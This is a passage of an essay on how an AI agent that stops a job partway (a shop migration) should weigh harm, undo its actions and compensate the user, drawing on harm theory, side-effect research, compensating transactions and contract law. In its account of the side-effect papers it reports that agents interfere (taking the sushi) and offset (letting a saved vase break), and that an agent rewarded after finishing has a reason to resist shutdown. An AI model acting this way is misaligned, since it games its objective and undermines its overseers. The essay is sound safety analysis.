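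The counterfactual account handles both of these cases, but has trouble when a second cause would have done the same damage. Suppose the agent leaves the old shop closed all Sunday, and the old platform then has an outage from 08:00 until midnight. The owner loses $80, but she would have lost the same amount without the agent, so on this account closing the shop did her no harm. Philosophers call this preemption, because one cause acts before another can. In a well-known example from Ben Bradley, Batman drops dead of a heart attack, and a millisecond later a flaming cannonball that would have killed him anyway hits his body. Most people would still say that the heart attack harmed him.

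On this account, too much can also count as harm. If Batman thinks of giving Robin a set of golf clubs and then keeps them, Robin is worse off than if he had received them, but it seems wrong to say Batman harmed him. An agent that fails to finish a job is like Batman if the finished job would have been a windfall for the user, but not if the user had a claim to it.

Klocksiem answers five objections to the account in *A Defense of the Counterfactual Comparative Account of Harm* (2012). More recently, *The Question-Centered Account of Harm and Benefit* proposes a revision in which a situation raises a question about what is good for the person, and only the alternatives relevant to that question count. This may well be an improvement, but someone then has to decide which alternatives are relevant when an agent stops.

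### Harm measured against a default

Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, offer a formal definition meant to handle both Batman cases, and they had autonomous systems in mind when they wrote it. They give each outcome a utility, a number for how good it is for the person. They also set a default utility, d, which is the level they compare the outcome with. An action x that led to outcome o harms the person if it meets two conditions, and strictly harms her if it meets a third:

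- H1. The outcome is worse than the default: u(o) < d.
- H2. There is an alternative action x′ such that doing x rather than x′ caused o rather than some better outcome o′, so that u(o) < u(o′).
- H3. The outcome is no better than the one x′ would really have led to, o″: u(o) ≤ u(o″).

The result in preemption cases depends mostly on what "caused" means in H2. An ordinary test asks whether the outcome would have been different without the action. Beckers and colleagues let us apply this test while holding some other facts as they actually were. In the outage case, the outage turned no customers away because the shop was already closed. If we hold that fact fixed and imagine the shop open, customers place orders, so the agent's closing the shop did cause the lost sales, and H2 holds. H3 also holds, because with the shop open the outage would really have cost her the same $80.

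That leaves H1. The agent harmed her if the default includes an ordinary Sunday's sales, but not if the default is what a shopkeeper can expect on a day when her platform is down. The causes are the same either way, so the disagreement is about what she was entitled to.

The moral question therefore becomes which default to choose, and Beckers and colleagues regard this as a strength of their definition. In the golf clubs case, they take the default to be no gift, so H1 fails. But if Robin has been Batman's caddy for years and has received new clubs at the start of every season, the default plausibly includes the clubs, and Batman harms him by keeping them. Withholding a tip harms a waiter in the United States but perhaps not in a European country where nobody expects one, even though the causes and the money are identical. Beckers and colleagues give no general recipe for choosing a default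 and say that reasonable people can disagree about it.

Dollar amounts make it easier to see how much the choice of baseline matters. *Quantifying Harm* (2022), by the same three authors, measures harm by taking the lower of the default and the better outcome o′, then subtracting the actual outcome. It uses the alternative that gives the largest figure, with a minimum of zero. Suppose a working old shop counts as $0 and a finished move as $1,200, leaving aside what the owner has paid. If the agent leaves the shop closed for two days, the lost sales put her at −$160.

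If the default is a working shop, the harm is $160. If the default is a finished move, the harm is $1,360 when the agent could have finished. When it could only have reopened the old shop, the harm is $160, even though the default is still $1,200. Beckers and colleagues compare outcomes with alternatives for a similar reason. Some diseases allow only a temporary cure, and it would be odd to say that a successful operation harmed the patient just because the default is full health. So an agent that cannot finish does no harm by stopping, on either default, if it reopens the shop in time. It may still have done harm by taking the job, if the owner would otherwise have hired the contractor.

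The list of alternatives can decide a case just as the default can. In another of their examples, a self-driving car detects a stationary car ahead. Its rules would give the driver, Bob, 10 seconds to take over, but the crash is 8 seconds away, so it steers into the safety fence and injures him. If the only alternative was to do nothing, the car harmed Bob but did not strictly harm him, because hitting the stationary car would have been worse. Bob says he could have avoided both crashes if the car had alerted him. If alerting him is added as an alternative, and he is right that he could have avoided both, the car strictly harmed him. The shop's provider could likewise describe the agent at 23:00 as choosing between a closed shop and a reopened shop with some broken pages. The owner would want to add a third option, waking her. The record made at the stop should therefore include what the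 agent could have done, as well as what it did.

*Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) instead compares the agent's action with a default action. They argue that in simple cases the strict version of the rival definition is nearly the same as theirs, except that it takes the largest harm over every possible default action and adds the default utility as a cut-off. The disagreement matters when someone follows the rules and things still go badly. Beckers and colleagues imagine a doctor who prescribes the standard drug to a patient, who then has a very rare and severe allergic reaction. If the default action is to follow the guidelines, the doctor did just that, and so caused no harm under the default-action definition. If an agent followed its exit procedure exactly and a shop is still closed on Monday, the agent's provider could use the same argument to deny harm.

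Whichever kind of default we use, someone has to choose it before the outcome is known, or each side will choose the one that suits it. *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* (Chen, 2026) proposes insuring agents action by action. The charge for an action is the risk of loss if the agent goes ahead, minus the risk if it takes a "safe default" that the contract specifies in advance. The safe default for sending an email is to save a draft, and for paying an invoice it is to prepare the payment for approval. For closing the old shop, it might be to leave the shop open and ask the owner.

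Chen stresses that the charge has no single correct value until the parties also agree on matters such as how the agent will carry on afterwards and how to measure risk. The proposal is a mathematical working paper that leaves the tests to companion work. It also exempts changes that the agent alone can reverse freely and at once. Closing a shop might be exempt while the agent is running, but not once the agent stops.

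### Baselines in research on side effects

Machine-learning researchers met the same choice from a different direction, when they tried to train agents not to damage things along the way. They mostly worked in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. An agent that earns a reward for crossing a room quickly may knock over a vase, because nobody thought to mention the vase. One remedy is to subtract a penalty for changing the world:

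total reward = task reward − β × (distance of the current state from a baseline state)

The factor β sets how much the penalty counts. In *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) at the AI company DeepMind compared three baselines: the starting state, the state the world would be in if the agent had done nothing since the start ("inaction"), and the state it would be in if the agent had skipped only its latest action ("stepwise inaction"). They tested these baselines in gridworlds, which are tiny simulated rooms made of squares.

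In one gridworld, a conveyor belt carries a sushi dish towards a hungry customer while the agent walks to a goal. When the penalty used the starting state as its baseline and either of the two more sensitive distance measures, the agent took the sushi off the belt. The customer eating it would have been an irreversible change, and the penalty applied no matter who caused the change. Krakovna and colleagues call this behaviour interference. On a scale where 1 is ideal behaviour, these agents scored 0, while an agent with no penalty scored 0.8. Agents with either inaction baseline scored close to 1. A shop agent with the starting-state penalty would have a reason to close the old shop on Friday evening, because new orders would change the shop from its starting state.

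The inaction baseline failed in another gridworld, where the agent earned a reward for saving a vase from falling off a conveyor belt. Without the agent, the vase would have broken, so an intact vase counted as a deviation. Under several versions of the penalty, the agent took the vase off the belt, collected its reward and then put it back to break, undoing the good its task had done. This is called offsetting. Stepwise inaction avoided both faults because it penalises each action once, when the agent takes it. To catch delayed damage, it also has to simulate what would follow if the agent did nothing from then on.

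Two years later, several of the same researchers changed their minds about the stepwise baseline. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) describes an agent that opens the front door to go shopping. If it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase and break it. The stepwise baseline penalizes the agent for opening the door, whether or not it closes it afterwards. Once the door is open, the vase will break if the agent does nothing, so the agent has no reason to prevent it. The paper recommends instead a baseline in which the agent does nothing from the start.

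An agent that stops partway is in this position. At 23:00 the old shop is closed, and it stays closed if the agent does nothing. Under the stepwise baseline, the agent therefore incurs no penalty for walking away. The baseline run from Friday gives it a reason to reopen the shop, but also a reason to delete the 60% of the catalogue it has copied, because without the agent the shop would still be open and the copy wouldn't exist.

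Krakovna and colleagues accept that some offsetting is good and some bad, and say the difference is whether the effect is part of the task's objective. Opening the door was only a means to reach the shops, so the agent should undo it. The intact vase was the point of the other task, so the agent should leave it intact. By this test, our agent should reopen the old shop and keep the copied products. They suggest rewarding the agent in every state where the task is complete, which would outweigh the penalty. That doesn't help with an abandoned task, which never reaches such a state.

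In *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021) found other problems with the suggestion. Some tasks have no clear end, a large reward for the finished state may lead the agent to ignore damage that comes with it, and an agent that keeps receiving reward after it finishes has a reason to resist being switched off. They concluded that offsetting was unsolved and that the field needed a new baseline. They also pointed out that doing nothing isn't always safe, since an agent that does nothing while driving on a motorway will probably crash. The 2018 paper had already noted the strange result that the agent gets no penalty for spilling coffee in the car if the car would have crashed under inaction.

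The 2020 paper is more useful on how to treat luck when we reconstruct what would have happened in the shop without the agent. Suppose a person walking through a room knocks over a vase 10% of the time. Krakovna and colleagues want to compare the agent's effects with what this particular person was going to do, rather than with an average over the possibilities, though they don't know how to implement this outside a simulation. For the shop, their approach supports using the 14 orders that actually came in over the weekend rather than the number that a typical weekend brings.

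Later work has changed relatively little. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) still uses stepwise inaction because it doesn't penalise inaction or penalise the same action repeatedly. *AI Agents Should be Regulated* (2025) argues that these penalties work only in simple settings like gridworlds, since they require the agent to observe its entire surroundings. According to *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026), researchers have mostly considered side effects when evaluating agents built on language models, though some newer systems block hard-to-reverse actions while the agent is running.

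The baselines also differ in purpose, as *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) makes explicit. The side-effects researchers used a baseline to measure how much an agent had changed its environment and to restrain the agent, whereas judging performance requires a baseline with a value attached. A finished move would leave the shop very different from how it would have been with no agent, and that is exactly what the owner wanted. The paper also mentions a baseline that Kosoy proposed in a 2021 blog post, the expected performance of an agent that always hands the decision to a human. For the shop, that would mean comparing the owner's Sunday with the one she would probably have had if the agent had woken her at 22:00 and asked whether to close.

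## Undoing the agent's work and returning what was paid

The agent's most obvious option before it stops on Saturday night is to reopen the old shop and remove the products it has copied to the new platform. It could do this by rollback or by compensating actions, and the two methods would leave the owner with different shops on Sunday morning.

### Going back to a saved copy

To make a rollback possible, someone saves a copy of the system before the agent starts work. If the agent stops partway, someone pauses everything that can write to the system, loads the copy and lets people back in. Nobody has to know what the agent did. As Colombo and Pace explain in *Recovery within Long Running Transactions* (2011), a perfect rollback leaves no trace of the original action or of its reversal. Saved copies take up a lot of storage, but the larger drawback is that loading one also removes whatever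 other people have done since it was saved.

On the old platform, loading Friday's copy would erase the 14 orders. A payment company holds the customers' payments, and its records aren't in the copy, so 14 people would have paid for goods that the shop had no record of selling. The owner could export the orders first and re-enter them afterwards, but she would then have to avoid charging anyone twice, and the shop might send everyone a second confirmation.

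Rolling back the new platform is harmless as long as only the agent has used it, because the platform then holds only the copies. So the better method can differ between systems within the same job.

Many agent frameworks also save the agent's own state, such as its conversation and its progress through the task. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Safe to Resume?* that restoring this state does not in general restore the outside world, including remote services, payment systems and mailboxes. If the provider returned our agent to its state at 18:00 on Friday, the agent's notes would list the shop as open even though it was still closed.

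### Cancelling each step in reverse order

The idea of building a long job around compensating actions goes back to *SAGAS* (Garcia-Molina and Salem, 1987), a paper on databases. A database transaction is a group of changes that takes effect completely or not at all, and a long one can hold up many short ones while it runs. Garcia-Molina and Salem proposed splitting the long transaction into a sequence of shorter ones, called a saga, so that other transactions could run in between. The database system guarantees that either every step finishes or compensating transactions "amend" what the finished steps did.

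Write T₁, T₂ and T₃ for the steps, and C₁, C₂ and C₃ for the actions that compensate for them. A saga that gives up after its third step runs like this:

T₁, T₂, T₃, C₃, C₂, C₁

Colombo and Pace use an online bookshop to show why the order matters. The shop takes a book out of stock, then packs it and charges the customer, then arranges a courier. If no courier is available, the shop unpacks the book and refunds the customer, and only then adds the book back to its stock. If the unpacking fails, the stock count shouldn't go up, because the book isn't on the shelf.

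A saga may therefore end by going forward to completion or by going back, but it may not stop partway. Like the surgeon comparison, this doesn't settle which ending is better in a given case. Engineers often call the two directions forward and backward recovery, but usage varies. Colombo and Pace count compensation as a kind of forward recovery because it corrects the present state rather than returning to an old one.

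They also note that a compensating action cancels a step that finished and isn't meant to repair one that failed halfway. How much the agent can undo therefore depends on how finely the job is divided. If "copy the catalogue" is a single step, the agent has no compensating action for a copy that stopped at 60%. If each product is a step, the agent can delete exactly the products it has copied.

For the shop, working backwards means reopening the old shop and then deleting the copies. The 14 orders remain because neither step affects them. This sequence also suits the owner, who gets her shop back at once and can wait for the slower deletion.

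### How good an undo has to be

Korth, Levy and Silberschatz (1990), in *A Formal Approach to Recovery by Compensating Transactions*, asked what a compensating action should achieve when other people have already used the results of the step it cancels. They wanted to leave those people's work intact. Their strictest standard, which they call soundness, is:

X(S) = Y(S)

S is the starting state. X is the actual history, including the original step, what others did with its results, and the compensating action. Y is an imagined history in which only the others acted. The undo is sound if X and Y, both starting from S, end in the same state. This test applies the no-agent counterfactual to one step of a job.

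Suppose the old shop lists 40 mugs. The agent sets aside 10 for the new shop, and customers then buy 6, which leaves 24. If the agent undoes its change by restoring the saved figure of 40, the shop will offer 6 mugs that it has already sold. If the agent instead adds 10, the count is 34, which is what it would have been without the agent. Adding 10 works because additions and subtractions give the same total in any order. Korth and his co-authors prove more generally that an undo is sound if each of its operations can swap places with every operation performed by other parties without changing the result.

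Many undos fall short of this. In one of Korth and colleagues' examples, 95 of the 100 seats on a flight are taken. Someone reserves the last five, the airline turns away a party of three, and the first person then cancels. The flight is back to 95 taken seats, but without the cancelled booking it would have had 98. Korth and colleagues consider this result acceptable even though it isn't sound. Reopening the shop on Monday would have the same defect, because the customers who found it closed on Sunday might have bought elsewhere.

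### Robust Agent Compensation

A programmer can write a compensating action for each step of a saga because the steps are known in advance. But an agent chooses its steps as it goes, so nobody can write recovery code for every path it might take. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with a software layer between the agent and its tools that uses a log to work out how to undo the agent's actions. In the paper's example, an agent books a flight and a hotel but can't get a car, so its user has paid for a trip that won't happen.

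RAC works as follows.

1. Before each tool call, it records the tool and its inputs and marks the call as pending. Afterwards it adds the result and marks the call as completed or failed.
2. It checks for errors. The agent's software reports some of these directly. Developers can also write prompts that have a language model look for results that make no sense.
3. If a call fails and the fault looks temporary, RAC tries again after a pause. If that doesn't help, it asks a language model for another tool that could do the same thing.
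4. If that fails as well, RAC reconstructs the order of events from the log and works backwards, so that it cancels a step before cancelling anything the step depended on.
5. For each call, it finds the compensating tool, such as "cancel flight" for "book flight", and takes the necessary inputs from the log, such as the booking reference.
6. It gives the agent a summary of what it undid. If a compensating action fails, the user gets an error report.

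The pairs of tools can come from the developer's settings or from a label in the tool's description. Perera and colleagues wrote the label as an addition to the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for describing tools to agents, so a toolmaker would only have to supply it once. If neither source provides a pair, RAC uses a language model to find one.

When no compensating tool exists, RAC assumes that the original call had no side effects. It does this because text printed on a screen can't be "unprinted", and an error message every time an agent printed something would make the system unusable. But an email can't be unsent either, and RAC would assume that emailing all the owner's customers had no side effects. Perera and colleagues acknowledge this gap and suggest that a later version might ask the user or have a language model judge whether the call had side effects.

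The experiments compared RAC with three alternatives: an ordinary agent built with the LangGraph toolkit, the same agent with instructions and examples on how to recover, and SagaLLM, which plans the whole job beforehand with a compensation for each step. On simulated customer-service tasks, RAC succeeded 97% of the time for an airline, 100% for a retailer and 99% for a telecoms company, while the ordinary agent succeeded 82%, 90% and 45% of the time. SagaLLM had similar rates to RAC, at 97%, 98% and 100%, but a run also counted as a success if the agent declined the task and left nothing behind. SagaLLM completed only 2% of the telecoms tasks, compared with 99% for RAC.

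Perera and colleagues also wrote three harder tasks, in which problems came up that the instructions hadn't mentioned. The table gives the number of successful runs out of three with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash model.

| Task | Ordinary agent | Agent told how to recover | SagaLLM | RAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule jobs on machines that break down temporarily | 0 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| The same, with permanent breakdowns | 0 | 0 | 2 | 3 |
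| Book flights for three people when the third booking always fails | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

The flight task, called the "Grand Rollback", is the closest to an abandoned job because the agent has to cancel two successful bookings and leave nothing behind. In a repeat with a stronger model, GPT-5.4, every system, including RAC, failed all three runs. The paper attributes such drops to hallucination and says that firm conclusions would need more results. It also lists 15 compensating actions for RAC on this task, though two cancellations should have been enough.

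The paper's main claim is that, on complex problems, RAC was 1.5 to 8 times better than recovery methods that rely on a language model, in both time and the amount of text the model processed. In an extra test of the permanent breakdowns, without the usual limits, SagaLLM went through ten rounds of replanning and about 34,000 unnecessary compensations (undo actions) before it gave up. However, RAC used more text than SagaLLM on the telecoms tasks, probably because it finished so many more of them.

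These results are reasonable evidence that a log can drive an undo without changes to the agent itself, but weak evidence of how often it will work. Three runs per problem is very few, and the paper reports three successes for RAC on one planning problem in one place and one in another. The comparison with SagaLLM is also imperfect, because Perera and colleagues couldn't get its published code to run, wrote to its authors without getting a reply, and repaired it themselves.

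Few other researchers have worked on this. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni et al., 2026), a June survey of agents that carry information from one session to the next, classified 435 works by what they covered. Retrieving stored information came up in 269 of them, and a rollback mechanism of any kind in 27, the fewest for any capability counted. The 27 aren't limited to undoing effects on the outside world, so work on that is probably rarer still. Ding and colleagues also point out that even tests like AppWorld, where agents act on simulated apps, check whether an action was correct but not whether it could be reversed. The survey covers research, so commercial products may do better or worse.

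### Why undo first

The agent's log and a list of compensating actions are enough for it to reopen a shop that it closed. It doesn't need to know about the contractor or what the move is worth to the owner. An agent that tries to get her closer to a finished move has to guess which products matter most to her and whether she would accept a shop with some pages missing.

An undo is also easy to check. The owner, or anyone else with access, can see whether the old shop is open, whether all 14 orders are there and whether the new platform is empty. They would find it much harder to agree on whether a shop that is 85% moved is better than one that is 60% moved. And with the old shop running, the owner can hire the contractor, try the agent again or drop the idea.

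Most of the work of making an agent's actions reversible can happen before the job starts, along with backups and trial runs. The developer can pair each tool with one that undoes its effects. I would go further than RAC and have the agent stop and ask before using a tool that has no pair, at least if that tool sends, publishes or pays.

Undoing still takes some judgment. In an example from Korth and colleagues, a customer returns a purchase, and the shop has to decide whether to offer a refund or store credit, whether to cancel the replacement stock it ordered after the sale, and whether to keep her on its mailing list. The shop can't answer these questions from the instruction "undo the sale" alone, because the answers depend on its policy. These decisions take less guesswork than finishing a stranger's project, so undoing seems the better starting point when the agent knows little about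 what the user wants.

### When to leave things as they are

Some actions can't be undone. Korth and his co-authors mention dispensing cash and firing a missile, and leave such cases out of their theory. An agent is more likely to take milder irreversible actions, but undoing everything else afterwards can still cause harm. Suppose our agent emailed the owner's customers at 21:30 with the address of the new shop. It can't recall the email. If it now deletes everything on the new platform, customers who follow the link will find an empty shop. RAC would probably do this, since it cancels every step it can and counts the email as harmless. It would be better to reopen the old shop and put a notice at the new address directing people back to it.

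The user may also want to keep the unfinished work, since another contractor might be able to start from the copied products. Deleting them saves her almost nothing because she has already paid for the month, and copying them again would take hours. The agent can hide them from shoppers and let her decide on Sunday. Once RAC starts to roll back, it rolls back everything, with no setting to keep part of the work. Perera and colleagues leave partial undos to future research.

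Other people may have built on what the agent did. If the owner's assistant spent Saturday evening rewriting product descriptions on the new platform, deleting the agent's copies would delete her work too. The agent couldn't learn this from its log, which covers only its own tool calls. It would have to check whether each product had changed since it made the copy, and leave the changed ones alone. Databases traditionally undid the dependent work as well, which could set off a long chain of further cancellations. Korth and colleagues studied compensation largely to avoid such chains.

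An undo can also be riskier than stopping in place. If the agent is stopping because the old platform keeps rejecting its commands, or because its own output has become unreliable, the same fault may make the undo fail or go wrong. In most of the RAC tests, a language model chose the compensating tools and worked out their inputs. If the agent got either wrong in the shop, it could delete products from the live catalogue instead of the copies. Reopening the shop takes one command and saves $80 a day from Sunday morning, while deleting the copies may take hundreds of commands and saves almost nothing. An agent with any doubt about its own reliability should therefore reopen the shop and leave the copies in place.

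Korth and colleagues require a compensating transaction to finish once it has begun, because an abandoned undo leaves another job half done. An agent with five minutes left before shutdown shouldn't start a deletion that takes twenty. It should reopen the shop, leave the copies where they are, and tell the owner what remains, with the caveat that an agent's statement about what it can or can't undo may be wrong.

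### The fee

Suppose the undo goes perfectly. The old shop is open, the 14 orders are in it, and the new platform is empty. The owner has still paid $60 for the agent and $150 for the new platform, and she has nothing to show for either. She is $210 down. (It is a coincidence that the weekend's orders also brought her $210 in the earlier example.)

Whether the $210 counts as a loss depends on the baseline. She made both payments before the agent started, so she has lost nothing compared with Friday at 18:00, but she has lost all of it compared with never having given the agent the task. Undoing the agent's actions can't recover the money, because neither payment was one of them.

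The restitution interest covers the $60 fee, which the provider received for a move that didn't happen. After a clean undo, the owner has none of the provider's work left. Once the provider returns the fee, her remaining loss is $150. Fuller and Perdue thought restitution had the strongest claim of their three interests, because without it one side gains the same amount that the other loses. The claim doesn't depend on wrongdoing, so it holds even if the agent had a good reason to stop. It is also easy to apply, since the provider knows what she paid and doesn't need to ask what the move was worth to her.

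If she keeps the copies, the provider has some argument for keeping part of the fee, but the share of the work it finished is a poor measure of how much to keep. Finishing 60 percent of the work would suggest keeping $36 of the $60 fee, but if the contractor still charges $700, the copies have saved her nothing. If he would take $20 off because of them, the provider could argue for keeping $20. That seems a weak argument to make to a customer who is $150 out of pocket, and the provider can avoid it by promising to return the whole fee, as in the notice suggested earlier.

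Some providers charge by usage rather than by the job. Undoing work also uses the model, and in the Grand Rollback test RAC needed about twice as much text as SagaLLM. If the provider bills the owner for the undo, she pays both for the agent's work and for its removal. A full refund should therefore include the cost of the undo. The agent also needs to reserve enough of its budget to complete the undo, just as it needs to reserve time.

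The other $150 is harder to recover. It went to the new platform, which kept its side of the deal by supplying the month of service she bought. The agent's provider never received the money, so it has nothing to give back. If the provider owes her any of it, the reason must be that she spent it because she was counting on the move.

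## Protecting what the user did and gave up in reliance

The $150 subscription is a reliance loss because it is useless to the owner unless someone moves the shop. She may have lost more by turning down the contractor, although she paid nothing to do so.

### What she spent and what she passed up

Fuller and Perdue left open whether courts should compensate for forgone alternatives, because it can be hard to say what caused such a loss and whether the other side could have foreseen it. In the second part of *The Reliance Interest in Contract Damages*, they pointed to cases in which courts had already compensated for more than the money spent performing or preparing to perform a contract. The German Civil Code, as they described it, limited some disappointed parties to the reliance interest but counted lost gains as part of it, apparently only if those gains were foreseeable.

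Counting the contractor makes a large difference to the shop owner. Suppose the old shop is open again, no sales are lost, and she gives up on the move.

| What the provider makes good | Total it pays her | Where she ends up |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $0 | −$210 |
| The fee | $60 | −$150 |
| The fee and the subscription | $210 | $0 |
| The position she would be in if she had hired the contractor | $860 | $650 |
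| The value of the finished move | $1,200 | $990 |

The $650 is the $1,200 the move was worth to her, minus the contractor's $400 and the $150 subscription. When we compare her position with the contractor's finished move, the $150 is an ordinary cost rather than a loss, because she would have needed the subscription whoever did the job. Refunding her $210 and adding the $800 she would have gained from the contractor's work would overpay her by $150.

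She would have ended up with $990 if the agent had finished, which is $340 more than with the contractor and exactly the difference between their prices. Fuller and Perdue pointed out that in a perfect market there would be no such gap, because anyone who passed up one deal could have had an equally good one elsewhere. They gave the example of a busy doctor who charges the full fee for a missed appointment. The fee replaces what he could have earned by giving the hour to another patient at the same price, though he seems to be claiming the profit he was promised. The owner had no second offer at $60, so she can't claim to have given one up.

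The $650 figure is also correct only if the contractor would have succeeded. If he finishes nine jobs in ten and charges nothing for the tenth, what she gave up was worth $570 on average.

The amount owed also depends on whether the alternative is still available. The contractor will still do the job, but now for $700. Under contract law, the disappointed party should use other ways of meeting her needs that remain open after the breach. Fuller and Perdue took this to mean that the law protects her only so far as she gave up something equally good. If she hires him now, she loses only the extra $300 by having turned him down earlier. If the provider refunds her $60 and pays her the $300, she ends up with $650 and her shop moved (1,200 − 700 − 150 + 300). This costs the provider $360 instead of $860.

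The $300 is also much easier to establish. It takes two quotes from the same contractor, and nobody has to decide whether the move is worth $1,200 to her, as long as it is worth more than $700. A provider willing to cover forgone alternatives would do better to promise the price increase than the lost benefit.

### Money she spent before the agreement

In *Anglia Television v Reed*, an English case reported in 1972, the actor Robert Reed agreed to appear in a television film and then pulled out. Anglia claimed £2,750 for the fees of directors, designers and others, although it had incurred only £854.65 of this after contracting with him. The Court of Appeal awarded the full sum because, in its view, Reed would have known that Anglia had already spent a good deal, and his withdrawal had wasted that money.

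Anglia can't have spent the earlier £1,895.35 because of a promise that Reed had not yet made. Lord Denning accepted in his judgment that Anglia would have lost the money anyway if Reed had never signed. The award therefore fits badly with any baseline based on where Anglia would have been without him. It makes more sense if the baseline is where Anglia would have been with a finished film, which might have earned the money back.

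Suppose the shop owner paid $90 for product photos in the new platform's format a month before she heard of the agent. She would have spent this without the agent, and the contractor can use the same photos, so I don't think the provider owes her for them just because the agent stopped. The case for payment is stronger when the failure ends the whole project. For example, the provider may have known that she needed the new shop for a trade fair on Monday, after which she might have no use for anything she had bought for the fair.

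The provider might object that a $60 job shouldn't expose it to a claim for a $150 subscription. Fuller and Perdue considered this objection and distinguished two kinds of reliance. "Essential" reliance is roughly what a person gives up to get the deal itself, including other contracts. They thought compensation for it should normally stop at the reasonable value of what was promised, because someone who gave more than that had made a bad bargain. "Incidental" reliance is what a person does because she expects to have the thing promised. In *Nurse v. Barns* (1664), a man paid £10 for six months' use of some premises and laid in a stock of goods. The owner broke the agreement, and the man recovered the £500 he had lost on the stock. Nothing suggested that he had overpaid for the premises, so Fuller and Perdue saw no reason to limit his recovery to £10.

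The subscription is incidental reliance of this kind, so the small fee doesn't by itself rule out a claim for the subscription, though the fee is still some evidence of how much risk the provider agreed to carry. The provider's position is weakest if it told her to subscribe before the agent started, because it then asked for the spending as well as foreseeing it.

### When the agent was right to stop

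Courts normally award these sums after a breach of contract, but an agent may have had a good reason to stop. Wonnell's *Expectation, Reliance, and the Two Contractual Wrongs* (2001) offers a way to think about such cases by separating the decision to make a promise from the later decision to break it. Protecting the expectation interest puts the other person where she would be if the promisor had not decided to break the promise, while protecting the reliance interest puts her where she would be if he had not decided to make it.

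A promisor may be excused from performing, for example because performance turned out to be impossible, and still be at fault for having promised so much. Wonnell thinks this can happen when the promisor knew or should have known of circumstances that made failure fairly likely, but made an unqualified promise anyway. He gives the example of the elder George Bush, who pledged not to raise taxes and then raised them. When Bill Clinton was asked how he could criticise the tax increase while the deficit was growing, he replied that Bush had been wrong to make the pledge.

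If the old platform starts rejecting the agent's commands, the agent may be right to stop. The provider may still have been wrong to tell the owner that her shop would be live by Sunday when it knew that platforms often reject such commands. She turned the contractor down because of that statement, whatever the reason for the stop. But if the provider told her about the risk in time and she went ahead, the first decision was also fair to her, and her claim for the $300 is much weaker.

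Wonnell thinks the expectation interest is the better measure when a party breaks a promise for gain. In his example, two children agree to swap baseball cards, and one takes the other's card and keeps both. It would be odd to let her just return the card when she could hand over the one she promised. A provider that stops a move halfway to sell the computing power to someone else seems closer to this child than to a provider whose agent has hit a fault.

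### When finishing would have left her worse off

When a job is worth less to the owner than it costs, full reimbursement leaves her better off than success would. Suppose she spends $210 on the move, but the finished move is worth only $100 to her. If the agent succeeds, she loses $110. If it fails and the provider repays the full $210, she breaks even.

Courts deal with this by subtracting the loss she would have made anyway. Under Section 349 of the Restatement (Second) of Contracts, reprinted as *Restatement (2d) 349 Reliance Damages* on H2O, Harvard Law School's casebook library, the injured party recovers her spending "less any loss that the party in breach can prove with reasonable certainty" she would have suffered if the other side had performed. Here that loss is $110, so she recovers $100 of her $210 and ends up $110 down, just as if the agent had finished. A later rule on performance-based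 damages, also on H2O, includes the same deduction.

Fuller and Perdue supported the principle with the example of a builder who has spent $5,000 on a contract that would have lost him $1,000. They thought most courts would award him $4,000, but they doubted that the rule should be absolute. If the breach was especially bad, a court might not want the person who broke the contract to benefit from the other side's poor bargain. They also noted that a court would probably not make the deduction when someone was only asking for the return of a benefit, so the owner could still claim her $60. In practice, the deduction would reduce what she could recover for the subscription from $150 to $40.

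I don't think an agent should apply section 349 when deciding how to stop. The deduction affects a payment, and the agent has the same reason to reopen a shop it closed whether or not the move was a good idea. The agent also rarely knows enough to calculate the deduction. Section 349 puts the burden of proof on the party in breach, and an agent's guess about what a move is worth to someone else falls well short of reasonable certainty. English law also puts this burden on the party in breach. In *CCC Films v Impact Quadrant Films* (1985), nobody could show whether lost film tapes would have earned back what the buyer had spent on them. The court awarded the buyer its spending in full because the other side had to prove that the money would have been lost anyway.

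A provider settling a complaint afterwards has a better argument for the deduction, but it would save at most $110, and it would have to tell a customer whose job it failed to finish that the job wasn't worth doing. I would make the deduction only if the owner had given the figures herself and the sums were large. The same information is more useful before the job begins. If she mentions then that the move would be worth about $100 to her, the agent should point out that she is about to spend $210 on it.

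### Stopping after help has begun

Contract law starts from an agreement, but tort law also covers people who promised nothing, began to help someone and then stopped. Under section 324 of the Restatement (Second) of Torts, a person who takes charge of someone helpless without a duty to do so is liable for the resulting bodily harm if he stops helping and leaves them worse off than when he took charge.

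Section 44 of the Restatement (Third) of Torts keeps this comparison by requiring the helper to take reasonable care not to leave the other person worse off than before he took charge. It also adds a second duty, which applies whatever the person's condition was when the helper took charge. If the person reasonably appears to be in imminent danger of serious physical harm when the helper wants to stop, the helper must first take reasonable care about that danger. A rescuer therefore can't justify leaving a man in the snow by saying that he found him there.

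Both sections concern bodily harm to people who can't protect themselves, so neither gives the shop owner a claim. They may be more relevant to an agent that is ordering someone's heart medicine when the pharmacy's website stops working. The user has no less medicine than before the agent tried, but she may think the order is on its way, so the agent should make sure that she or someone who can help her knows about the problem before it gives up.

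New York's highest court drew a different line in *H. R. Moch Company v. Rensselaer Water Company*, summarised on H2O. A water company had a contract with a city to supply its hydrants. When a building caught fire, the water pressure was too low, and the fire destroyed a nearby warehouse. The warehouse owner argued that the company knew of the fire promptly and could have supplied the water, but the court rejected the claim. Judge Cardozo wrote in 1928 that a person has a duty to continue if their conduct has gone so far that stopping would do an injury, not just withhold a benefit, and he found that the water company had only withheld a benefit. *Espinal v. Melville Snow Contractors* (2002), reproduced by FindLaw, quotes the test as whether the person "launched a force or instrument of harm" or stopped where inaction is "at most a refusal to become an instrument for good".

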